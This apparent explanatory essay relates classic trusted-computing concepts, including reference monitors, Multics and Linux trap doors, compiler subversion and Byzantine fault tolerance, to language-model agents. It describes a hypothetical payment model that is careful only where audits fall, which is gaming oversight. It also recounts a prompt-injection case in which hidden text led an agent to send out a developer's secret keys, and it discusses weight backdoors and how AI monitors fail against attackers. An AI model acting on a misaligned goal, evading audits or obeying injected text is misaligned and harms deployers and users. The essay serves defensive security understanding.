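# Trusted code that has bugs and trusted components that might pursue their own goals

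## What "trusted" means, and four ways a trusted component can fail

In computer security, a trusted component is a part of a system whose failure can break the system's security policy, the rules for who may see, change or spend what. A bank's vault door is trusted in this sense, and so is the employee who knows the combination. The US military began working on this problem in computers in 1967, when people with different security clearances had begun to share one large machine. Since then, engineers have mostly worried that trusted software contains mistakes, and sometimes that someone has tampered with it.

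Companies now let large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run commands and approve actions. This adds the worry that such a model might act on a goal nobody meant it to have. Security engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much difference this makes, and their debate uses some older terms.

### The trusted computing base

Paying suppliers is a useful example because accountants worked out the rules long before computers. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) describes the classic arrangement, in which different people approve the order, the delivery and the payment, and the company writes a cheque only for the amount of an order that it approved and received. Suppose a program replaces the person who approves payments. It compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and approves the payment if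 they agree. The policy is that the company pays only for goods it ordered and received.

Lampson calls a component trusted if the system can meet its specification only when that component works. Together, these components make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. The TCB includes the payment program and everything it depends on, such as the operating system and the processor, since a correct program gives wrong answers on a broken machine. It does not include the program that prints remittance slips, because that program can crash without any money going to the wrong place.

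The trust boundary separates the parts a system relies on from the parts it has to check or contain, and where it falls depends on the policy. If the company also promises to keep suppliers' bank details secret, the slip printer moves inside the boundary, because it handles those details.

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a standard for rating computer security known as the Orange Book, defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as all of a system's protection mechanisms. It also requires designers to ensure that protection does not depend on anything outside the TCB.

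Designers try to keep the trusted base small because somebody has to check it. The Department of Defense warned that confidence in the base becomes harder to establish as its code grows, and that no test of something as complex as a computer system can be exhaustive. In Lampson's example, the software that schedules several lifts and answers calls from many floors may be very complicated, but a simple brake that depends on nothing else stops a car if it exceeds a fixed speed. Only the brake has to work correctly to keep the passengers safe. Similarly, staff can prepare purchase orders in a huge, buggy word processor, as long as a very simple program then displays the finished order and asks a person to confirm it.

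### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave this small core its standard form. The US Air Force had asked how people with different clearances could safely share a computer. Anderson's panel answered that existing machines could not do this safely, because their designers had guarded only against accidents, and a user who wrote hostile programs could take over the machine. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

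Anderson set three requirements:

- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can simply rewrite it.
- The system must invoke it on every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases, or whether the system really does always invoke it.

Anderson then applied these to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system ran on the user's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the check. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

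### Trusted without being trustworthy

A component is "trusted" if a system relies on it, and "trustworthy" if there is evidence that it deserves that reliance. GCOS III was trusted even though it had many security holes. Everyday English uses "trust" for both meanings, so "we don't trust the model" can express an opinion of the model or claim that the system doesn't rely on it, and that claim may be false.

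It can be false because trust in the engineer's sense follows from how the parts connect, whether or not anyone grants it. Anderson recognized in 1972 that if a designer exempts some programs from the reference check, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and must be as tamper-proof and analysable as the monitor itself.

Suppose the company replaces its payment program with a language model that reads each invoice and recommends "pay" or "hold". As long as a clerk compares every recommendation with the paperwork, the policy depends on the clerk. Once the recommendations go straight to the bank, the model is in the trusted computing base, even if the security team never reviewed it or the company's documents list it as untrusted. In an in-between case, a clerk approves four hundred recommendations a day without reading them. The clerk is nominally a check, but the policy holds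 only if the model's recommendations are correct.

Programming tools have moved in this direction. Claude Code is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a command line. In its auto mode, a classifier, itself a model, allows or blocks the agent's actions, many of which the user would otherwise have to approve by hand. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported that the developer, Anthropic, was making this mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August. If a user's policy is that the agent must not delete the production database, and nothing else prevents it from doing so, then the classifier is in the user's trusted computing base.

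Much recent research tries to keep the model out of the trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating a model as an operating system treats any running program, as something that might attempt anything. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor, built on Anderson's requirements, that every effect of an agent must pass through before reaching the outside world. Its trusted base consists of the monitor, the isolation layer and the host computer. But unless the model runs inside the isolated environment, *Kairos* also has to assume that the company supplying the model over the network does not collude with the attacker.

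Other papers are less consistent about what they count as trusted. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts language models outside the TCB, but lets a classifier that is also outside make some policy judgements, such as whether a document is sensitive. By Lampson's test, that classifier belongs inside the TCB, because the policy fails when the classifier errs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls the model an untrusted code generator but also lists its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as part of the TCB.

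Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the model has become a central part of the TCB in many agent systems, although its behaviour is probabilistic and hard to interpret. They give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time; an attacker will look for the other 1%. This conflicts with *Kairos* less than it seems to, because *Kairos* describes a system its designers want, while Christodorescu and colleagues describe the systems that companies tend to run.

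### Four causes of failure

Suppose the payment system approves an invoice it should have held. This could have happened in at least four quite different ways.

The component could have a bug. If a programmer wrote code to compare the amounts but forgot the currencies, an invoice for 40,000 dollars would match an order for 40,000 yen.

A trusted component could contain a trap door, a deliberately planted flaw that does nothing until a secret trigger activates it. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a cash machine whose programmer adds a few characters to the line that checks the customer's PIN, so that 9999 works with every card. A payment program could contain a similar line that approves any invoice with a certain reference number. In the early 1970s, Air Force evaluators planted trap doors in a real operating system,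 Multics. The equivalent in a language model is a backdoor in the weights, which someone could install by secretly adding chosen examples to the training data.

Or an outsider could have hijacked the component through its input, which engineers call prompt injection. The invoice might contain a line of tiny white text saying that the finance director has already cleared the payment and that the system should approve it. A language model reads its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so it may act on the line as if the company had written it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them to an attacker's server. The agent sent them with `ping`, a harmless-looking network command that the tool allowed without asking.

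The remaining possibility is that the model acted on a misaligned goal, which training could have produced. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and repeatedly adjust them so that the network gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Then they have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write rules such as "hold the invoice if the goods did not arrive". The resulting model does well on the data and the scoring, but it may do so for reasons the developers did not have in mind.

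Suppose the scoring rewarded the payment model for clearing invoices without drawing complaints. The model could score well by checking every invoice properly, or by clearing any invoice that nobody is likely to check again.

A model has a "goal", as the word is used here, if its outputs tend towards the same result across many situations, adapting to the circumstances in whatever way leads there. People similarly say that a chess program "wants" to trade queens when it is ahead. A model can have a goal in this sense without being conscious, having desires or being able to put the goal into words. A misaligned goal is one that the model's developers and deployers did not intend.

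The difference from a bug shows when conditions change. If the company starts auditing every invoice above 10,000 dollars, the currency bug carries on as before, but a model whose behaviour tends towards avoiding complaints would become careful above 10,000 dollars and stay careless below it. The distinction is not sharp, though, and nobody can tell from a single wrong approval which kind of failure a model has.

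Anthropic gave a similar list, without trap doors, in a 2026 engineering post on its auto mode. An agent may do harm because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows planted instructions, or "pursues a goal of its own". Anthropic said it was not seeing the last of these in practice at the time. It had tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, which it had examples of from internal testing, and argued that blocking a harmful action works whatever the cause.

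| Cause | Who supplies the aim | When it enters | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Nobody | Specification, coding or maintenance | Any input that meets the faulty condition |
| Trap door | The person who planted it | Design, building, delivery or upkeep | A secret signal |
| Hijacking through input | The outsider who wrote the input | While the system is running | The component processes the planted text |
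| Misaligned goal | No person; it comes out of training | Training | Any situation where the goal and the deployer's wishes part ways |

The causes can combine. A thief who discovers the currency bug can do as much damage with it as with a trap door. A company can limit the damage from any of these causes by capping what the program may pay.

### Where a misaligned goal fits among known flaws

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory documented 50 real security flaws and sorted them partly by how each one got into its system. Inadvertent flaws are bugs, such as a failure to check an input. Intentional flaws can be malicious, such as trap doors, or nonmalicious, such as a debugging facility that also lets people bypass the security controls. The sorting was meant to help organisations decide how to prevent flaws. If most flaws are accidents, it makes sense to spend money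 on code review and testing. If the serious ones are malicious, an organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and do more penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

Bugs and trap doors fit this scheme easily. Hijacking fits less neatly, because the flaw is the model's readiness to act on the malicious instructions in the invoice. That readiness is partly deliberate. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent has to pick up new instructions as it works, for example from the documentation of a tool it is about to use. So "intentional but nonmalicious" seems about right for this flaw.

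A misaligned goal is harder to classify. Landwehr and colleagues did not wish "to endow programs with intentions", and used "malicious code" only as shorthand for code that a person had introduced with malicious intent. By that rule a misaligned goal is inadvertent, since no person meant it. But Landwehr and colleagues also thought that accidental flaws escape detection because they tend to sit in rarely used parts of a program, whereas malicious flaws escape it because somebody has hidden them. A misaligned goal could behave more like a trap door than a bug, even though nobody meant it, because its failures could cluster where no one is looking, as with the invoices below the audit threshold.

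A misaligned goal fits no better in the nonmalicious intentional class. Landwehr and colleagues put covert channels (unplanned paths along which information can leak) there because these often arise from services the designers wanted. One could class a goal that arises from training the developers wanted there for the same reason, but a model can act on a misaligned goal without any outside party, whereas a covert channel does nothing until somebody exploits it.

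They did not expect the two main classes to be hard to tell apart in practice, because "inadvertently created Trojan horse programs are hardly likely". A Trojan horse is a program that does a useful job while exploiting its user's permissions in ways the user does not intend. A payment model with a misaligned goal would be close to an inadvertently created Trojan horse.

Ten years later, Landwehr co-wrote a broader scheme with colleagues including Avizienis and Laprie. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) classifies faults from eight viewpoints, but it still attributes malicious objectives only to people.

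The remedies have the same problem as the labels. When a goal comes from training, there is no faulty line for a code reviewer to find and no disloyal programmer to screen out. That leaves testing, which Landwehr and colleagues expected to work much better on accidental flaws than on deliberately hidden ones.

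## What classic security assumed about intent in trusted code

The engineers who shaped computer security in the 1970s worried a great deal about malice as well as mistakes, even inside the trusted computing base. But they expected the malice to come from people, such as a programmer who planted harmful code or a spy who altered the software on its way to the customer. A component with aims of its own would therefore be only partly new, because malice in trusted code was already a concern but the software itself was not thought of as its source.

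James Anderson's Air Force panel worried about suppliers as well as hostile users in 1972. It said that people were reluctant to certify existing systems partly because companies outside Air Force control had developed the operating systems. *Computer Security* (2013), a reprint of a 1979 article by the Air Force officer Roger Schell, opens with an imagined briefing in Moscow. A KGB officer announces that the penetration of American computers is the greatest breakthrough in intelligence collection since the breaking of the German and Japanese ciphers. Schell had reason to find this plausible because he had helped penetrate the Pentagon's computers a few years earlier.

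### The Multics evaluation

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one large Honeywell computer. Its designers, many of them at MIT, had made security a goal from the start, and in the early 1970s it was probably the most secure system on the market. The Air Force wanted to use it in the Pentagon for people with different clearances and proposed strengthening its security first. Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough, so the Air Force had two officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, try to break in. They reported the results in 1974, and *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints that report with a commentary.

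The two worked as they thought a real agent would, taking or changing data without alerting the system's staff. They debugged each attack on an Air Force machine before trying it on the one at MIT. They soon found ordinary flaws in the hardware, software and operating procedures. But an agent who depends on a flaw loses access once somebody repairs it, so they also planted trap doors.

One of these went into a routine in the most privileged part of the system. The added instructions ran where the routine would normally have finished, and compared 72 bits supplied by the calling program with a stored password. If the two matched, the routine copied any word of protected memory to wherever the caller wanted; otherwise it finished as usual. Karger and Schell altered every library copy of the routine and then set back the modification dates, which the maintenance staff checked regularly. They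 had first picked a different routine, but switched when they learned that programmers were about to rebuild it. They estimated that someone with a recent computer science degree and nine months' experience of Multics would need 18 hours of work and 80 dollars of computer time.

Honeywell learned of this trap door in the spring of 1973 and removed it before it could reach other customers. To see whether Honeywell would deliver a trap door, Karger and Schell altered another routine on MIT's development system for the newer 6180 model. Honeywell shipped the altered software, and the two officers confirmed that it had arrived on the machine in the Pentagon's basement. Their 1974 report hinted at what they had done, but nobody found the change until about a year later, when the altered routine returned an odd error during an intensive security audit by General Motors of its own Multics system.

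The planted change was harmless as shipped, but altering one more instruction would have turned it into a working trap door. That may be why Multicians, a website run by one of the system's designers, states that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180 Multics, although Karger and Schell cite another page of the same site for the discovery at General Motors. Whether or not it counts as a back door, an outsider's change to a privileged routine passed Honeywell's quality checks and reached the Pentagon. It was discovered through a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

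In their commentary, Karger and Schell compare trap doors with "Easter eggs", jokes that programmers hide in commercial software and that appear when a user enters a secret key. Most managers had never authorised these jokes. An Easter egg is technically much like a trap door, and Karger and Schell thought the main difference was the developer's intent.

### The trap door in the compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, which the machine runs. Karger and Schell had altered only the object code, so anyone who read the source would have seen nothing wrong. But the trap door would have vanished the next time somebody compiled the routine. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code partly so that the customer could recompile it.

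The 1974 report explained how an attacker could get around that precaution by altering the compiler. When the altered compiler compiled a module from the privileged core of Multics, it would add a trap door to the object code and leave it out of the printed listing. When it compiled the compiler's own source code, it would add the whole mechanism to the new copy. This would work because the Multics PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I. The attacker could then restore the original source code everywhere. A customer could read all the source code for the operating system and the compiler, find nothing, rebuild both, and still end up with a trap door.

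Karger and Schell didn't build this attack. They judged that it would cost perhaps five times as much as their others, and that even a cost several hundred times higher would matter little to a foreign intelligence service. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built it in an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better citation. Karger and Schell supplied a copy of their report, and a later reprint of the lecture cites it.

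The Defense Department's Orange Book addressed this danger for its highest class of system by requiring developers to generate new versions with a compiler under strict configuration control, which means managing and recording every change. This rule limits who may work on the compiler, but the customer still has to rely on those people.

### Subversion as a kind of attack

Myers gave this sort of attack a name and a place among the others in a 1980 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Anderson, Irvine and Schell (2004), in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, take over Myers's three classes:

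- Inadvertent disclosure comes from an accidental state of the system or a human error, with no attack needed.
- Penetration is a deliberate attempt to exploit a flaw that is already there.
- Subversion is the covert undermining of a system's controls by someone who can influence its design, building, delivery or upkeep.

In the payment example, a clerk who accidentally sees another supplier's bank details has witnessed an inadvertent disclosure. A supplier who discovers the currency bug and bills a 40,000-yen order at 40,000 dollars has penetrated the system. A thief who takes a job at the software company to write that bug into the program has subverted it, though the faulty line could be identical to the one the supplier exploited.

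Subversion suits an attacker with money and patience. A penetrator depends on existing flaws, which a routine update may remove, whereas a subverter can plant a trap door where it is likely to survive new versions. Someone else can use the trap door, perhaps years later, so a government behind the operation can plausibly deny it. Subversion is also more powerful than a Trojan horse, because a trap door inside the trusted base bypasses permission checks altogether, while a Trojan horse has only its user's permissions.

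Emory Anderson, a naval officer studying at the same school, wanted to show decision makers how little work this takes. In *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat* (2002), he added eleven statements to the kernel, or core, of Linux, in two unrelated places. Some went into the code that handles damaged network packets. Each packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect transmission errors, and Linux normally logs and discards a packet whose checksum is wrong. The added code first checked whether the wrong checksum was 213 or 2113. If so, it switched the trap door on and read a user's number from another field of the packet. The other statements went into the code that checks file permissions, where they gave that user access to every file. A packet with the wrong checksum 312 or 3112 switched the trap door off.

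In the demonstration, a file server refuses a user access to someone else's files. After the attacker sends one packet, the user can read and change those files. After another packet, the server refuses access again. No suspicious program runs at any point, and the attack requires no mistake by the administrators, only that the machine be connected to a network.

Anderson planted the statements openly on a test machine and didn't try to disguise them, so the experiment shows that a trap door is easy to write, but not that it is easy to get past other programmers. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a Princeton CITP blog post, describes a disguised trap door from the following year. Someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines that looked like a check for misuse of a function. A programmer would write two equals signs to test whether the caller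 was the all-powerful "root" user, but the intruder had written one, which made the caller root.

Larry McVoy, a developer, noticed the change because it had no link to a record of approval. It was also missing from the primary copy of the code. *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt* reproduces an email in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, remarked that the same lines could have been very hard to detect in a project's core source tree, since two lines in five million do not stick out.

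### Why testing cannot show that a trap door is absent

Anderson and colleagues hold that a buyer who suspects a trap door cannot rule one out by reading the source code or hiring testers.

Reading the source code is not a reliable way to find subversion, because a subverter may have altered the compiler or the object code and left no trace in the source. Even a trap door in the source can go unnoticed because modern systems contain so much code. Developers tend to leave code alone if they don't understand it and it causes no trouble, so an attacker can help a trap door survive by making its code obscure.

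To explain why testing fails, Anderson and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A sealed box adds two numbers, each 72 binary digits long. The tester has to declare that it adds correctly for every possible input, or else produce a pair of numbers that it gets wrong. Each number can take 2^72 values, so there are

2^72 × 2^72 = 2^144 ≈ 2.2 × 10^43

pairs to try. At a billion tests a second this would take about 7 × 10^26 years. If the box gave a wrong answer for just one pair, which only its designer knew, it would pass any test that anyone could afford.

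A trap door with a 72-bit password, like the one in Multics, would be easier to find if the tester knew where to enter the password and how to tell when it had worked. The search would then take at most 2^72 guesses, or about 150,000 years at the same speed. In practice the tester doesn't know whether there is a trap door, where its trigger goes or what it does, and could hit on the right trigger by luck without noticing. Emory Anderson's version shows how much of the difficulty comes from this ignorance. Its checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a tester who suspected the mechanism could try them all in an afternoon. But few testers would think of sending damaged packets to find out whether file permissions still worked, and an attacker could easily choose a longer trigger.

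An accidental bug could also sit on a single pair out of 2^144. What makes the trap door worse is that somebody knows the pair. If a million randomly chosen sums come out right, the customer can reasonably expect nearly all ordinary sums to come out right too, because a bug that testers almost never meet is one that users almost never meet. The designer of the box will go straight to the one pair that fails. So testing can provide good evidence about accidents and very little about an opponent who has chosen where the failure will occur. (Researchers have since trained hidden triggers of this kind into language models.)

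The argument is about showing that trap doors are absent. Testers sometimes find a particular one, as the General Motors audit did, and Karger and Schell thought penetration testing was useful for finding some kinds of flaw. But when a team finds nothing, they wrote, this shows only that *that* team found nothing. Anderson and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that the manufacturer in the 1970s could not locate some planted trap doors even after being told how they worked. They cite Karger and Schell for this, but Karger and Schell's commentary mentions only the hint in the report and the year that followed.

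### Verification by construction

Anderson and colleagues propose a solution: build the system so that people can check its internal parts. An engineer would make the 72-bit adder from 72 small units, each of which adds one column and passes a carry to the next, as in addition on paper. Each unit receives two binary digits and a carry, so it has eight possible inputs. (Anderson and colleagues count four, apparently leaving out the carry.) Testing every unit on every input takes 576 tests. The engineer can then show with a short argument that correct units, correctly linked, always give the correct sum.

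They call the equivalent for an operating system "verifiable protection". The designers first confine security enforcement to a small kernel that no program can bypass, along the lines of James Anderson's reference monitor. They write the security policy as a mathematical model and prove it sound. Then they trace every operation the kernel offers to a rule in the model. They also show that all of the kernel's code is needed either to enforce the policy or to protect the kernel itself, so a trap door would show up as code that served neither purpose.

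The method combines formal proofs with careful argument, so it isn't a proof in the strict sense, as Anderson and colleagues admit. Outsiders have to be able to inspect the result and find it convincing. If the tracing ends at the source code, it will miss anything that a subverted compiler adds afterwards, which is why the Orange Book's rule about compilers matters. But engineers have used the method on real systems. The builders of Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Defense Data Network, chose it because they were worried about subversion.

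Anderson and colleagues dismiss some better-known alternatives. Proving that code does what it should doesn't help unless someone also shows that it does nothing else. Schemes that try to improve security by improving the development process, such as the Capability and Maturity Model for security engineering, assume that everyone on the team wants to produce secure software, which is false if even one member is a covert subverter.

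The common view of classic security is partly right, because much of the industry did work as though failures were accidents. Emory Anderson complained in 2002 that people had ignored subversion for nearly twenty years, and Karger and Schell found that most organisations still relied on quality testing and friendly hackers. The writings that take malice most seriously also come from a small group. Schell co-wrote the Multics report and the 2004 paper, and co-supervised Emory Anderson's thesis. Even so, some of the group's ideas became official guidance.

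### Open and closed environments

In June 1985 the Defense Department published rules on how secure a computer had to be for a given use. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) sets them out, and its companion, *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), explains them. The Center lists Schell among the people who formulated the rules.

The rules start from a number called the risk index, which measures the gap between the most sensitive data on a system and the least cleared person who uses it:

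risk index = data sensitivity − user clearance

An uncleared user rates 0, a user with a Confidential clearance 2, and one with a Secret clearance 3. Confidential data rates 2, Secret data 3, and Top Secret data 5. The data scale skips 4 because losing Top Secret data would do "exceptionally grave" damage to national security, while losing Secret data would do "serious" damage. If every user is cleared for all the data, the index is normally 0.

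Suppose a system holds Top Secret data and some of its users have only Secret clearances. The index is 5 − 3 = 2, so the rules require at least a class B2 system. The Orange Book's classes run from D, for systems that qualify for nothing higher, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Class B2 requires, among other things, a carefully structured trusted base that follows a formal model of the policy. Class B3 requires a trusted base that meets all of the reference monitor's conditions, and A1 adds formal verification of the design.

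Karger and Schell had also considered this case for the Pentagon in 1974, where a system would hold Top Secret data and some users had only a Secret clearance. They concluded that an improved Multics could handle it in what they called a benign environment. This depended on an administrative decision that no user would try to break in, since everyone had at least a Secret clearance. The improved Multics received a B2 rating in 1985.

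The 1985 rules applied a similar test to the people who wrote the software. An environment was "closed" if the developers and maintainers of its applications had sufficient clearance to give an "acceptable presumption that they have not introduced malicious logic", and if configuration control protected the applications from malicious logic introduced by anyone else before or during use. Otherwise, it was "open". "Applications" here means all software that does not enforce the security policy, including parts of the operating system.

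| Risk index | Example | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All users cleared for all data | None, C1 or C2, depending on use | Same |
| 1 | Confidential users, Secret data | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | Secret users, Top Secret data | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | Confidential users, Top Secret data | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | Users cleared only for sensitive unclassified data, Top Secret data | A1 | B3 |
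| 5 | Uncleared users, Top Secret data | Beyond current technology | A1 |
| 6 or 7 | Uncleared users, Top Secret data in special compartments | Beyond current technology | Beyond current technology |

Vetting the developers does not change the general minimum requirement at an index of 1 or 2. At 3 or 4, it lowers the requirement by one class. At 5, it determines whether the system is allowed without further safeguards, such as guards and locked rooms.

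The Center thought that most systems were in open environments, where it assumed that malicious applications were present and would attack the trusted base. In closed environments, background checks and control over changes had already made malice unlikely, so the Center wrote that the main threat from applications was "not malicious logic, but logic containing unintentional errors" that someone might exploit. This explanation comes close to the common claim about classic security, but the Center applied it only to closed environments.

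The background checks were fairly modest. Developers needed only a Secret clearance, even if the system would hold Top Secret data. For a Secret clearance, investigators typically searched the FBI's fingerprint and investigative files and a defence index of past investigations. Such a search could support only a presumption that a developer was trustworthy.

The rules also define malicious logic as hardware or software that someone intentionally includes "for the purpose of causing loss or harm". As with Landwehr and colleagues' "malicious code", the intent must be a person's, so a component's own misaligned goal would not count.

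### Vetted authors and verified code

Classic security offered two kinds of assurance against malice in code. One came from vetting the people who wrote the code and controlling who could change it, and the other came from verifying the code itself.

The Center relied on clearances for application developers because it had few other ways of judging what applications might do, and because it was impractical to build all software to the standard of security software. It judged the trusted base mainly by its code, using extensive functional testing, penetration testing and a mapping between the security model and the design. If Anderson and colleagues are right about the adder, the testing does little against a well-made trap door, so protection depends mostly on the mapping.

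Vetting is relatively cheap and works for programs of any size, but it has to cover everyone who touches a system during its whole life. Anderson and colleagues point to espionage cases in which people with clearances turned out to be spies. Even a loyal team is not enough, since nobody on the Multics team was disloyal when the trap doors went in. Karger and Schell broke into the MIT system from outside, using computer time the Air Force had bought. They had worked on Multics but had left months before anyone thought of the evaluation. Vetting therefore needs the kind of record-keeping that exposed the Linux intruder in 2003.

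Verification doesn't depend on the author's loyalty, at least for the parts of a program it covers. But it needs a small program, an exact statement of what the program should do, and people who know how to prove that the program meets it, who were scarce. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work, including a project to rebuild Multics around a verifiable kernel. By 2002, Karger and Schell found that the major vendors largely ignored verification. They thought vendors would probably say that customers would not pay for it, but customers said that nobody had offered them the choice.

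Vetting assumes that any malice in a program comes from a person, and verification assumes that people can trace each part of a program to a stated purpose. Both assumptions are reasonable for code that people write line by line, but people disagree about whether vetting or verification can provide the same assurance for a language model.

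## The view that intent makes no difference to a sound design

Designers can avoid the dispute over vetting and verification by ignoring what a component is trying to do. On this view, a sound design already assumes that any component nobody has verified will do the worst it can. Suppose the bank refuses to pay out more than $5,000 a day on the payment model's instructions. Then a bug, a trap door, a line of white text and a misaligned goal can each cost the company at most $5,000 a day. The security team doesn't have to work out which one it faces, or whether language models have goals at all.

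Security engineers thought this way long before language models existed. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and approve transactions. Most engineers design for Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, but a network controlled by an enemy is more like Satan's computer, whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

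Anderson and Needham give the example of a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while the central computer was busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Wear and tear would almost never have turned one valid account number into another, so the design was probably good enough for Murphy's computer, which fails only by accident. They suggest that engineers who build fault-tolerant systems might also find it helpful to imagine a thoroughly wicked computer.

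### Generals who may do anything

Byzantine fault tolerance is a mathematical version of this idea. It means that a group of computers keeps working correctly even if some of them behave arbitrarily. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, orders the others, his lieutenants, to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

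No method works for three generals if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

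A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it has received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all end up with the same three versions and make the same decision. In general, n generals can survive f traitors only if

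n ≥ 3f + 1

That means four generals for one traitor, seven for two and 31 for ten. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, traitors can no longer misreport what someone else said, and the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

The proof does not depend on why a general is a traitor. The generals stand for processors, and a loyal general is a processor that works. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty unit that sends a weak signal, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. Engineers can save money by assuming that a broken computer will stop responding and never give a wrong answer, but Lamport and colleagues thought that assumption was too risky for systems that need extremely high reliability. Someone who holds the view that intent makes no difference would treat a language model like any other processor.

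### How an attacker turns error into malice

Another reason not to sort components by intent is that an attacker can change the intent. Schneider (2007), a draft textbook on computer security, describes a common way to do this. A programmer sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input and assumes the input will fit. An attacker supplies a longer input, which spills into neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the instruction the program should run next, the attacker can overwrite the address and choose what the program does.

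An attacker who exploits a bug can take control of a program even though its programmer only made a mistake. Prompt injection can give an attacker control of a language model without a mistake in anyone's code. A designer who planned for malice only in components with suspicious authors would be unprepared for both.

A monitor with a given error rate also provides less protection against an opponent than against accidental faults. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If its errors were random and independent, an attacker who kept rephrasing a request would have an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within about 300. Real attackers can do better because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, they can use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but break the policy,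 and an input that worked once may well work again.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare such a monitor with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as if it were code. Many defences rely on this bit because it works every time, and they doubt anyone could build the same defences on a bit that worked only most of the time. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), makes a similar complaint about commercial "guardrail" products, whose vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that is unacceptable in web security.

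People who hold this view want security to come from deterministic checks, such as access control and isolation. They may add a probabilistic check, but they don't rely on it. If everyone built systems this way, it would be hard to see what considering a model's goals could add.

### Where the failures fall

Lamport and colleagues did have to consider intent in one place, the design of signatures. For processors that malfunction at random, they proposed a simple scheme. Each processor has a secret odd number K and signs a message by multiplying it by K and keeping the remainder after division by P, a power of two. The receiver reverses this by multiplying the signature by a matching number and again keeping the remainder. If P is 16 and K is 3, the matching number is 11, because 3 × 11 = 33 leaves a remainder of 1. The message 5 then has the signature 15, and the receiver checks that 15 ×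 11 = 165 leaves a remainder of 5.

A processor that produces random output has a one in P chance of hitting the right signature, and the designer can make P as large as necessary. But anyone who knows the 11 used to check signatures can easily work out the 3 used to create them, so every processor that can check a signature can also forge one. They wrote that if "a malicious intelligence" might be guiding the faulty processor, designing the signature becomes a problem in cryptography.

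A defender of this view can reply that the designer should have used cryptography from the start, and that seems right. But assuming the worst takes work, because the designer has to find every place where the system relies on a probability and ask whether that probability would still hold against an opponent.

Trust in a component often relies on a failure rate. Suppose the payment program makes one million decisions, of which 100 are worth $100,000 each and the rest $1 each. If a bug strikes at random in 0.01% of cases, the expected loss is

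0.0001 × (100 × $100,000 + 999,900 × $1) ≈ $1,100

There is a 99% chance that the loss would be even smaller, about $100, because the bug would miss all the large payments.

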